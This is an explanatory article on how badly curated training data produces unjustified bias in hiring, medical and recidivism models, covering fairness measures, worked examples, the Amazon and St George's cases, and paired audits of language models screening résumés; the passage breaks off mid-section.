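# Bias from badly curated population data in hiring, medical diagnosis and recidivism prediction

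## What is unjustified bias, and how does badly chosen data produce it?

A predictive model has unjustified bias when its scores or errors differ between groups of people and no difference relevant to the decision explains why. Employers use predictive models to filter job applicants, hospitals use them to diagnose patients or to pick patients for extra care, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Each model learns from training data, which are records of people and what happened to them. Curating the data means choosing whom to include, what to record about them, and which outcome to predict. Poor choices can let past injustices or gaps in the records affect decisions about people who never appeared in the data.

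Statisticians also use "bias" in a morally neutral sense, for any estimate that is wrong on average. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of predicted delivery times that are consistently a few hours early. Bias in this sense wrongs nobody in particular. The bias that matters in hiring, medicine and criminal justice falls on groups, and calling it unjustified requires an argument as well as a measurement.

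### How a model learns from past cases

A training example has two parts, the features and the label. The features are facts known about a person at the time of the decision, such as years of experience or blood pressure. The label is the outcome the model must predict, such as whether the person was hired, was ill or was rearrested. Training is a search for a rule that turns features into scores as close as possible to the labels.

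*Classification*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares the best possible score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the share of people with that combination who had the outcome. If 30 of 100 past patients with a certain height and weight had diabetes, the next such patient scores 0.3. In symbols, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y for the label. No data set holds enough people to fill every cell of the table, so learning algorithms approximate it. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. A threshold of one half produces the fewest mistakes, but it should move if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

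The label is this procedure's only link to a person's actual merit or health. Testing doesn't help much. Developers usually hold back part of the data and compare the model's predictions with the labels in that part, so if prejudiced managers supplied the labels, a model that repeats their prejudice is scored as correct. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such cases "tainted examples" and notes that models trained on them look good under standard evaluation. Testing misses gaps in the sample in the same way. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017), in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, point out that held-back data from a skewed sample have the same skew and so fail to reveal it. A developer can therefore report high accuracy in good faith for a model that misjudges people.

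### Counting mistakes group by group

An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show who bears the mistakes. Suppose 100 women visit a clinic and 40 of them have a disease. A model gives 50 of the women a score of 0.7 and the other 50 a score of 0.1, and the clinic calls back everyone with the higher score. Of those it calls back, 35 are ill, as are 5 of the 50 it sends home.

| Measure | Definition | In the clinic |
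|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the outcome | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model flags or selects | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share whom the model flags | 15 of 60, or 25% |
| False negative rate | Among people with the outcome, the share whom the model fails to flag | 5 of 40, or 12.5% |
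| Calibration | People with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group | 35 of the 50 women at 0.7 are ill (70%); calibration requires 70% of the men at 0.7 to be ill too, and likewise at 0.1 |

The model is right about 80 of the 100 women. To tell whether it is biased, we need the same count for men. If the false negative rate for men were 5%, the clinic would be sending ill women home at two and a half times the rate of ill men, and we could not tell this from the 80% accuracy alone.

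Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being assessed depends on what a "positive" means. In hiring, the model flags the people it recommends, so a false negative is a suitable applicant who loses a chance at a job. In criminal justice, the model flags the people it rates dangerous, so a false positive is someone who would not have reoffended but may be jailed anyway. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion. Fairness measures can also conflict with each other. When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated but imperfect score will generally have unequal error rates. This conflict is central to the dispute over the American recidivism score COMPAS.

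### When a difference is unjustified

A gap in any of these numbers is not enough to show whether anyone has been wronged. A model that predicts breast cancer should score women higher than men, because women get the disease far more often. Other gaps are harder to interpret. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues imagine an employer whose offer rate is 20% higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. The assessment may be biased, or the qualities the employer legitimately wants may be unevenly distributed between the groups. An outsider without access to the model or its training data often can't tell which.

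Definitions of algorithmic bias tend to pass over this difficulty in a single word. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, adopts one under which a system favours some groups "without a justified reason for such unequal impacts". Everything then hangs on "justified", and philosophers do not agree about it. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, collects six accounts of what makes discrimination wrong:

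- It relies on traits that have no bearing on the decision.
- It generalises about a group when better information about the individual is available.
- It springs from a belief that the group is inferior.
- It demeans the group, whatever the decision maker believes.
- It penalises people for traits they cannot control.
- It makes people pay again for an injustice they have already suffered.

A fire department might reject all women because fewer women than men meet its strength requirement. Even if the statistic is correct, the policy is open to the objection that a fitness test would sort applicants far better than sex does. Another employer might require an accounting credential that one group holds more often than another. People who accept the same hiring figures can still disagree about whether this is fair. On a narrow view of equal opportunity, which requires only that similar people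 be treated similarly, the employer has done nothing wrong. Someone who thinks employers should discount differences produced by past injustice may object. On a third view, fairness depends on how society distributed the chance to earn the credential.

Statistics can show that a criterion fails to predict performance, which removes the usual justification for using it. But they can't settle which of the moral views is right, and no single measure can show that a process is fair. For example, *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but picks carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen group will then perform worse on average and acquire a bad track record, which later models can learn from.

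*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the open problems with machine-learning data sets as legal, ethical and functional, and the resulting harms can be divided the same way. Functional harm means worse predictions for one group, as when a diagnostic model misses more illness in women. Ethical harm means unfair treatment, which can occur even when the predictions are excellent. Genetic data might forecast someone's health better than anything else, but many people would still object to an employer who rejected applicants on that basis. Legal harm is the breach of a legal duty. US employment law recognises two main forms, disparate treatment (intentional discrimination, including through a stand-in for a protected trait) and disparate impact (a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification).

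The three often coincide, but they don't have to. A model that performs badly for a small group of patients may break no law. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) likewise warn in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that unequal outcomes do not always signal unlawful discrimination. Under US federal guidelines, a difference of more than 20% between two groups' chances of selection may be grounds for a lawsuit, but the employer can still win by justifying the practice.

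### Routes from curation to bias

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) begins with two imaginary colleagues. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves it. The other trains a model to rate applicants for laboratory jobs, using scores that people gave earlier candidates, and finds that it rates women lower. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model doesn't improve.

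The heart-attack model had too few examples. The hiring model had plenty, but their labels were bad, and he had collected more of the same. In Suresh and Guttag's formal description, a sampling function, s, picks people from the population, and two other functions, r and t, turn the facts about those people into recorded features and a recorded label, respectively. Collecting data on more people changes s, which doesn't fix a fault in t. Which repairs can work therefore depends on how the bias entered the data. Six routes matter most for records about people.

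In hiring, the problem comes from using **past decisions as labels**. Barocas and Selbst (2014) write in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that flawed data allow algorithms to "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". Using performance reviews instead may not help, because the managers who write them may be prejudiced too.

**Proxy labels** stand in for something harder to measure. A firm looking for good employees might use sales figures, and a health system looking for its sickest patients might use the cost of their care. Even sales figures depend partly on customers' prejudices. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider bias in labels especially serious because it is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to what the designer meant to predict, whereas bias in a feature need not. In medicine, the usual proxy for having a condition is being diagnosed with it. If doctors miss a disease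 more often in one group, a model trained on their diagnoses will rate that group healthier than it is.

**Groups can be missing or underrepresented in a sample** for several reasons. Data collected in Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis. Even a representative sample of adults aged 18 to 40 might include only 5% pregnant people, which gives a model little data on them. Medical records may cover only people ill enough for a doctor to test. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures. About 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them was markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Underrepresentation causes such errors only where the groups differ in a way that matters to the prediction. If a symptom means the same thing in everyone, examples from one group help the model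 make predictions for another.

**Records shaped by enforcement** depend on where people look for problems. If a company inspects one factory more often than its others, it will record more errors there even if the workers are no worse, and those records will then seem to justify more inspections. Arrest records have the same weakness wherever police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

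**Inputs that reveal group membership** rarely create a bias by themselves, but they let a model reproduce one that is already in the labels, even after someone has removed race or sex from the file. Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that this is why blocking protected categories rarely protects anyone. In the textbook's data, visiting the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, too small to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such clues, and together they identify sex fairly well. A developer can't simply delete every clue, because some are also relevant to the decision. The age at which someone began programming, for example, correlates with gender but also reflects the applicant's experience.

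**Text that carries old associations** matters because résumés and clinical notes are text. Many language systems represent each word as a list of numbers derived from the words that tend to appear near it. Suresh and Guttag describe a study in which Garg and colleagues found that representations built from a given decade's writing contain that decade's stereotypes, with "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Machine translation also shows the effect. Turkish has no gendered pronouns, so a system that translates an English sentence into Turkish and back has to choose between "he" and "she". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that the real share of women in the occupation and the habit of writing "he" when the sex is unknown together predict the choice almost perfectly.

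### Is the data alone to blame?

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening photographs turned a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The remark started a bitter public argument between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team.

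Suresh and Guttag object that LeCun's statement treats data as a finished object, cut off from the people and decisions that produced it, though they do not call it false. Of the seven sources of harm they list, only historical, representation and measurement bias arise in making the training data. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups for whom the same feature means different things, and learning bias comes from training choices that widen a gap in performance. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative benchmarks. For example, dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test faces, so a product could perform badly on them and still score well overall. Deployment bias comes from using a model for a job it was not built to do, as when a court uses a score of future risk to help set the length of a sentence.

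Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that an algorithm can itself be biased for a given task. Her example is the alphabetical order that school boards in the Toronto area used to assign pupils to online classes in 2020. The boards ran short of teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks. The pupils whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese Canadian. The bias came from the ordering itself, so there was no data set to repair.

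The Toronto case is good evidence that a neutral rule can discriminate, but weaker evidence about predictive models, because it didn't involve a trained model. The studies behind "learning bias" bear more directly on LeCun's claim. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a training method designed to protect privacy lowers accuracy most for groups with few examples, and Hooker and colleagues found that shrinking a model to save memory can have a similar effect. In these studies the gap between groups grew even though the data stayed the same, but the gap began with a shortage of data on some groups, so LeCun is partly right.

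Much of the disagreement is about what "data" includes. Most of the six routes are data problems if the word covers the choice of label and population. If it means only the rows in a file, a firm can keep adding rows without fixing the fault. *Bias in the Machine?* also summarises Hooker's point that fixing a data set requires knowing in advance which sensitive attributes cause the harm and having them reliably recorded for everyone, conditions that rarely hold.

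### A worked example with 2,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to a company, and 500 of each were qualified. The managers hired 80% of the qualified men, 50% of the qualified women and nobody else. The company then trains a model on these applications to predict who was hired. Each application lists the person's sex and enough about their skills to tell whether they were qualified.

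| Applicants | Number | Hired in the past | Best score for "hired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 500 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Qualified women | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Unqualified men | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified women | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the last column are the ones that minimize the model's error in training. Suppose a share p of some group got the job and the model gives everyone in that group the score s. A common measure of error, the average squared distance between score and label, is then p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which simplifies to (s − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when s equals p, which for qualified women means a score of 0.5 and an error of 0.25. Giving them the 0.8 that equally qualified men receive would raise the error to 0.34, so training pushes the model away from equal treatment.

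The model also passes the usual checks. It is calibrated with respect to "hired", since the managers hired 80% of the people who score 0.8 and half of those who score 0.5. If the company uses it to fill 500 posts from an identical pool, taking the highest scores first, it hires 500 men and no women. The prejudiced managers had hired 650 people, including 250 women. The model's selections match the managers' decisions for 1,650 of the 2,000 applicants, or 82.5%, and no rule based on these features can do better. But measured against who was qualified, the model's false negative rate is zero for men and 100% for women. A real company would struggle to calculate those rates because its files record who was hired but seldom who was qualified.

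Training the model on ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would not change any score. Deleting the sex column works in one case, when nothing else in the application reveals sex. The model then can't tell the 1,000 qualified applicants apart by sex, and because the managers hired 650 of them, it scores them all 0.65.

Applications usually do reveal sex, though. Suppose every woman's application names a women's college and no man's does. The model can then give 0.5 to qualified people from those colleges and 0.8 to other qualified people, as before. Lipton and colleagues prove this in general. If the protected attribute z can be calculated from the other features x, so that z = g(x), then any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which doesn't use the deleted column. They add that the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect than the original.

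They concede that a perfect stand-in for sex is unlikely, but partial ones are common. Suppose only 300 of the 500 qualified women list a women's college, and the managers hired qualified women at the same rate whether or not they did. The managers hired 150 of those 300, so qualified applicants from women's colleges still score 0.5. The model groups the other 200 qualified women with the 500 qualified men. The managers hired 500 of these 700 people, so each scores about 0.71. The 200 women now rank level with the men, while the other 300 rank below them all because of where they studied. Each further detail that is more common among one sex helps the model separate the 200 women from the men, and moves the scores back towards 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women.

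## What did Amazon's recruiting model learn from past résumés?

Between 2014 and about the start of 2017, Amazon built software to pick out good job applicants, but the software marked down women. Reuters revealed this in October 2018 in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The case is a standard example of a model learning prejudice from past hiring, but the evidence is thin. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project, and nobody has published the training data, the models or any error rates.

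### What Reuters reported

An Amazon team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh wanted software to search the web for people worth recruiting and rate each from one to five stars. One source described the goal as feeding in 100 résumés, getting back the top five and hiring those people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

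By 2015 the company had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models lowered the score of any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills common among the applicants, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

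Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were close to random. Executives lost hope and disbanded the team, so sexism alone does not explain why Amazon dropped the tool.

Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. There is no public evidence of how many women, if any, missed out on a job because of the tool.

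Amazon continued to pursue automated hiring. *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (ERE, 2022) describes a leaked memo about a later system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. *Amazon unveils hiring software aimed at eliminating human interaction* (Stephens, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company announced software that replaces the face-to-face interview in mass hiring.

### How a word gets a negative weight

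Dastin does not say what kind of models Amazon used or what outcome they learned to predict. The usual explanation assumes that they learned to predict whether Amazon had interviewed or hired a past applicant. That would explain how the word "women's" could come to count against an applicant.

A simple text model gives every term a weight and adds up the weights of the terms in a résumé. In logistic regression, a common version, the total is the logarithm of the odds that the résumé is selected. Suppose recruiters had selected 10% of résumés without the word "women's" and 6% of otherwise similar résumés with it. The best-fitting weight for "women's" would be ln(6/94) − ln(10/90), or about −0.55, and no one would have to label the word as related to sex for the model to learn it.

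If engineers set this weight to zero and retrain the model, it can still apply part of the penalty through other terms among the 50,000, as happened with the women's colleges in the example with 2,000 applicants.

People disagree about whether the male majority in the data would have been enough to cause the bias. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, thinks so. She writes in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software favouring résumés like those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley is more sceptical of this kind of explanation. He argues in *Carefully taught* (2018) that a model should estimate each applicant's probability of acceptance, which is affected by human bias but not by the overall proportions of men and women.

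Either explanation could be right, depending on what the models were trained to predict. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and a company fairly hires 10% of each. A model that predicts the chance of being hired gives both groups a score of 0.1. But a model that ranks people by their resemblance to past hires compares them with 90 men and 10 women, and it may mark women down even though the hiring was fair. Without knowing what Amazon's models were predicting, we can't tell whether they were copying recruiters' prejudice or just the makeup of the applicant pool.

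### The admissions program at St George's

Lumley was comparing Amazon with a British case from three decades earlier, which is much better documented because a public body investigated it. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. The school received about 2,500 a year and rejected three-quarters of them without an interview, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. About 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so the first round mattered a great deal. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than people.

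Franglen did by hand what a learning algorithm now does automatically. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a program to imitate their choices, and adjusted its rules until the results matched. In 1979 the program and the school's human assessors both graded the applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. *A Blot on the Profession*, a March 1988 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, stresses that the program only reflected bias that was already there.

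The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. Collier recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that he asked the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, and the administrator told him that the first applicant would get an interview and the second would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports. Collier had carried out a very small paired audit, a test that compares two applications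 identical except for signs of group membership.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). According to the BMJ editorial, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The Commission decided not to serve a formal notice on the school. The school offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

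Sixty applicants out of 2,000 is 3%. A program that wrongly turned away 3% of applicants could still have agreed with perfectly fair human selectors 95% of the time. The actual selectors were not fair, so some of the agreement was shared prejudice. The school trusted the program because of its agreement rate, which could not have revealed the problem.

The school also had more direct warnings. During an internal review, staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them the rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. In 1984 William Evans, the administrator whom Collier later found at the computer, had raised concerns about discrimination. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

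The bias did not show in the make-up of the student body, because St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Many had entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places after exam results come out. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of non-Caucasian entrants got their places this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Younge argues that the non-Caucasian candidates did so because they had earned the grades, which suggests that the first screening had underrated many of them.

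### Can a model be less biased than the people it learned from?

Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, argues that a model trained on human decisions need not copy their bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications, each labeled by whether the candidate received a job offer. The model used education, work history, skills and the other words on the résumé, but generally not names or demographic data.

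Over roughly a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applicants. It estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, were guaranteed an interview, and recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. The guarantee raised the share who got an interview by about 30 percentage points, and the rest withdrew. Because the coin flip was random, any extra offers in the guaranteed group came from people whom the recruiters would have turned down. Cowgill could therefore estimate how well those people did:

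pass rate = (extra offers per applicant) ÷ (extra interviews per applicant)

Guaranteeing interviews to 100 of these applicants led to about 30 extra interviews and 11 extra offers, so 37% of the extra interviews led to an offer. Recruiters had most often rejected such applicants for a lack of qualifications.

Cowgill reports that these applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those whom both the model and the recruiters liked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, though another passage in the draft gives about 15%. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

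The coin flip makes this much stronger evidence about hiring models than the Amazon story, but it covers only one job at one company. Some of the comparison figures in the draft are still placeholders, and the sections on subgroup differences and the role of noise contain only headings. The findings about women and minorities are therefore supported by less published detail than the overall result. Cowgill's CV of November 2023 still listed the study as a working paper. A separate field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, also found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later employment success substantially better than recruiters did.

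### When noise helps

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that human decisions are noisy as well as biased. A recruiter who usually rejects people from lesser-known colleges might interview one on a good day, or a more lenient colleague might review the application. Cowgill compares these lapses to accidental experiments, because some disfavoured candidates get interviews and the model can learn from how well they do.

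Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Type A candidates pass 60% of their interviews and type B candidates pass 30%, but the recruiter is biased towards B and picks A only some of the time. The company's files record who received an offer but not who got an interview, so a candidate the recruiter never picked looks the same as one who failed.

| | Recruiter picks A 40% of the time | Recruiter picks A 20% of the time |
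|---|---|---|
| Recorded success of A | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
| Recorded success of B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% |
| Model's choice | Always A | Always B |
| Interviews passed under the recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| Interviews passed under the model | 60% | 30% |

In the first case the model corrects the bias. In the second it makes things worse. The better candidates used to get a fifth of the interviews because decisions were inconsistent, but the model is consistent, so they now get none.

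In general, let q be the share of the time that the recruiter picks A, and let a and b be the pass rates of A and B. The model prefers A when qa > (1 − q)b, or equivalently when q > b/(a + b). Here the threshold is one third. If A's pass rate were 90% and B's were 10%, the threshold would be only one tenth, so a little noise in the recruiter's choices is enough to expose a bias that greatly lowers the pass rate.

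The same formula shows the limits of this remedy. If the two types are equally good, the threshold is one half, and a recruiter who leans towards B at all will fall short of it. Noise can reveal that a rejected group is better than the favoured one, but it can't secure equal treatment for a group that is just as good. Even when the model picks the right candidate, it underrates them. In the first column, A looks only a third better than B but is really twice as good.

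Noise also helps only if the label contains some information besides the recruiter's preference. In Cowgill's experiment, that information came from interviews, which other people conducted. If the interviewers are prejudiced too, the interview may not help. In the example above, if interviewers failed half of the type A candidates who deserved to pass, A's recorded pass rate would drop to 30%, and no amount of noise in the recruiter's choices would make the model prefer A.

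St George's had neither advantage. Franglen fitted his program to the selectors' gradings, with no later results to correct them, and the selectors were consistent enough for a set of rules to reproduce nearly all their choices. In Cowgill's theory, models can reduce bias most where human decisions are erratic and hard to predict, so a close fit to past decisions is a reason for caution. Cowgill suggests that recruiters may treat college majors or grades inconsistently enough for a model to overcome their bias, but that bias about race or gender may be too consistent. Companies can also create the missing variation deliberately by interviewing some people the model would reject.

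### Compared with whom?

Cowgill compares a model with the recruiters it would replace, whereas most critics compare it with a standard of fair treatment. A model can improve on the recruiters and still treat applicants unfairly. For example, if recruiters penalise inexperience heavily and the model penalises it lightly, inexperienced applicants are better off with the model, even though it still counts inexperience against them.

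A negative weight on "women's" shows that Amazon's model lowered an applicant's score when the word appeared on a résumé, which is hard to justify. It does not show whether women would have done better or worse with Amazon's recruiters than with the model, and nobody has published that comparison.

Once recruiters see a model's advice, it is hard to separate its influence from their own judgment. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters who didn't know what the model had recommended agreed with 60% of its choices, excluding candidates who had withdrawn. When recruiters knew the model's recommendations, they agreed with 85%. Amazon's recruiters may never have relied on the tool alone, but seeing its recommendations could still have changed whom they chose.

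## Do language models that screen résumés favour some applicants?

Most tests find that they do, but the favoured group varies between tests. Amazon's tool learned from the company's files, and the St George's program imitated the school's selectors. But a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can rate applicants for an employer whose files were not used to train it. A prominent 2024 study found an advantage for White and male names, while several other audits, mostly of newer models, have found modest advantages for Black and female names.

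### Screening without an employer's files

A language model needs only a description of the task to screen résumés, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), whereas a conventional hiring model needs past applications with labels such as "hired". The employer pastes a job advertisement and a résumé into the language model and asks for a score.

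Developers train these models in two stages, and bias can enter at either. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The label is whatever word the writer used next, so the model picks up how people write about nurses, engineers and men called Jamal. In the second stage, known as post-training or alignment, developers adjust the model towards answers that people prefer, using a second data set whose labels are human opinions about what makes a good answer. Gaebler and colleagues consider this stage key to avoiding openly discriminatory output, but warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. For example, if raters reward generosity towards disadvantaged groups, some of that generosity could carry over into hiring scores.

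### Swapping the names

An outsider usually can't inspect either data set, so researchers rely on paired audits like the one Joe Collier improvised at St George's. The method comes from field experiments on human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The callback rate was 6.5% for Black-sounding names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for White-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports both sets of figures and applies the same design to language models.

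A paired audit works best when its pairs differ only in the trait being tested. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) varies the applicant's name, title and pronouns, as well as an opening adjective, a phrase about leadership and a sentence about colleagues. These extra cues make the applicant's sex more obvious, but an adjective such as "strong" is also praise, so a difference in scores might not be due to sex alone.

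Whether a test finds bias also depends on which résumés it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés that carry names with the same résumés without names. One model rated an underqualified applicant lower whenever the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a man or a woman, or a Black, Hispanic or White person. Comparing only the Black names with the nameless version would have wrongly suggested racial bias.

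### White names ahead, until the names are equally common

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that convert a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. An employer can embed a job description and a set of résumés, then keep the résumés whose embeddings are closest to that of the job description. All three models derive from the open model Mistral-7B.

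Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and added a name to each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, so only the first name indicated race or sex. For each job, they kept the 10% of résumés that matched most closely and checked whether each group made up a proportionate share of them. Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for sex.

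The models favoured White names in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured male names in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. The remaining tests showed no significant difference. Black men did worst, with White men favoured in all 27 tests that compared the two. The evidence for a preference for men is weaker than for White names. When Wilson and Caliskan compared men and women of the same race, the models favoured women's names more often than men's, for both Black and White applicants.

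The racial result also depends on how common the names are. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in written text as the Black names. When they switched to names that appear equally often, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

The models may therefore have been reacting to how rare a name was as well as to the race it suggested. The distinction matters to anyone trying to fix the model. If the problem is rare names, the training text contains too little about some people, but if it is race, the model has learned prejudices from text that contains plenty about them.

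### The opposite result in newer models

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger audit on 14 models from eight companies. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and one invented candidate, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The candidates came in pairs with the same education, work history, age and sex. The only difference was that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model was tested on four pairs for each of 6,006 entry-level postings, or 24,024 pairs in total.

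Only the pairs with two different answers affect the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which the White candidate alone gets a "yes", c the number in which the Black candidate alone does, and n the number of pairs:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those gaps could be due to chance, given how many models were tested. The audit also compared men with women for all but one model. Ten of the 12 later models in that comparison favoured women. The table shows half the models.

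| Model and release date | Pairs in which the two names got different answers | Gap by race, in points | Gap by sex, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 5.8% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 9.5% | No significant gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 3.8% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 15.2% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
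| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 11.7% | No significant gap | 0.68 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 7.4% | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 5.9% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points found among human employers. This comparison understates the difference, because GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of candidates, while the employers in Boston and Chicago called back fewer than one in ten. Since the model rejected so few candidates, its gap means that it turned down candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names.

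A model with no overall gap can still be sensitive to names. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 11.7% of pairs, twice the rate of GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences favoured each race about equally often. Some of these differences may be random. Gao and colleagues used a setting that should make a model repeat its answer exactly, but *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used the same setting and still ran every résumé 20 times to allow for variation between runs.

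### Did later training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed the models past neutrality and then, as developers improved it, back towards neutrality, but they did not test this. Running the same audit on one model before and after its post-training would test it directly. Their evidence of a change between generations is also limited for the older generation, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the panel from before 2024.

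Gaebler and colleagues' results make a simple story about generations less plausible. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, titles and pronouns and replacing the applicant's college. Eight models then summarised the candidate's qualifications from the résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

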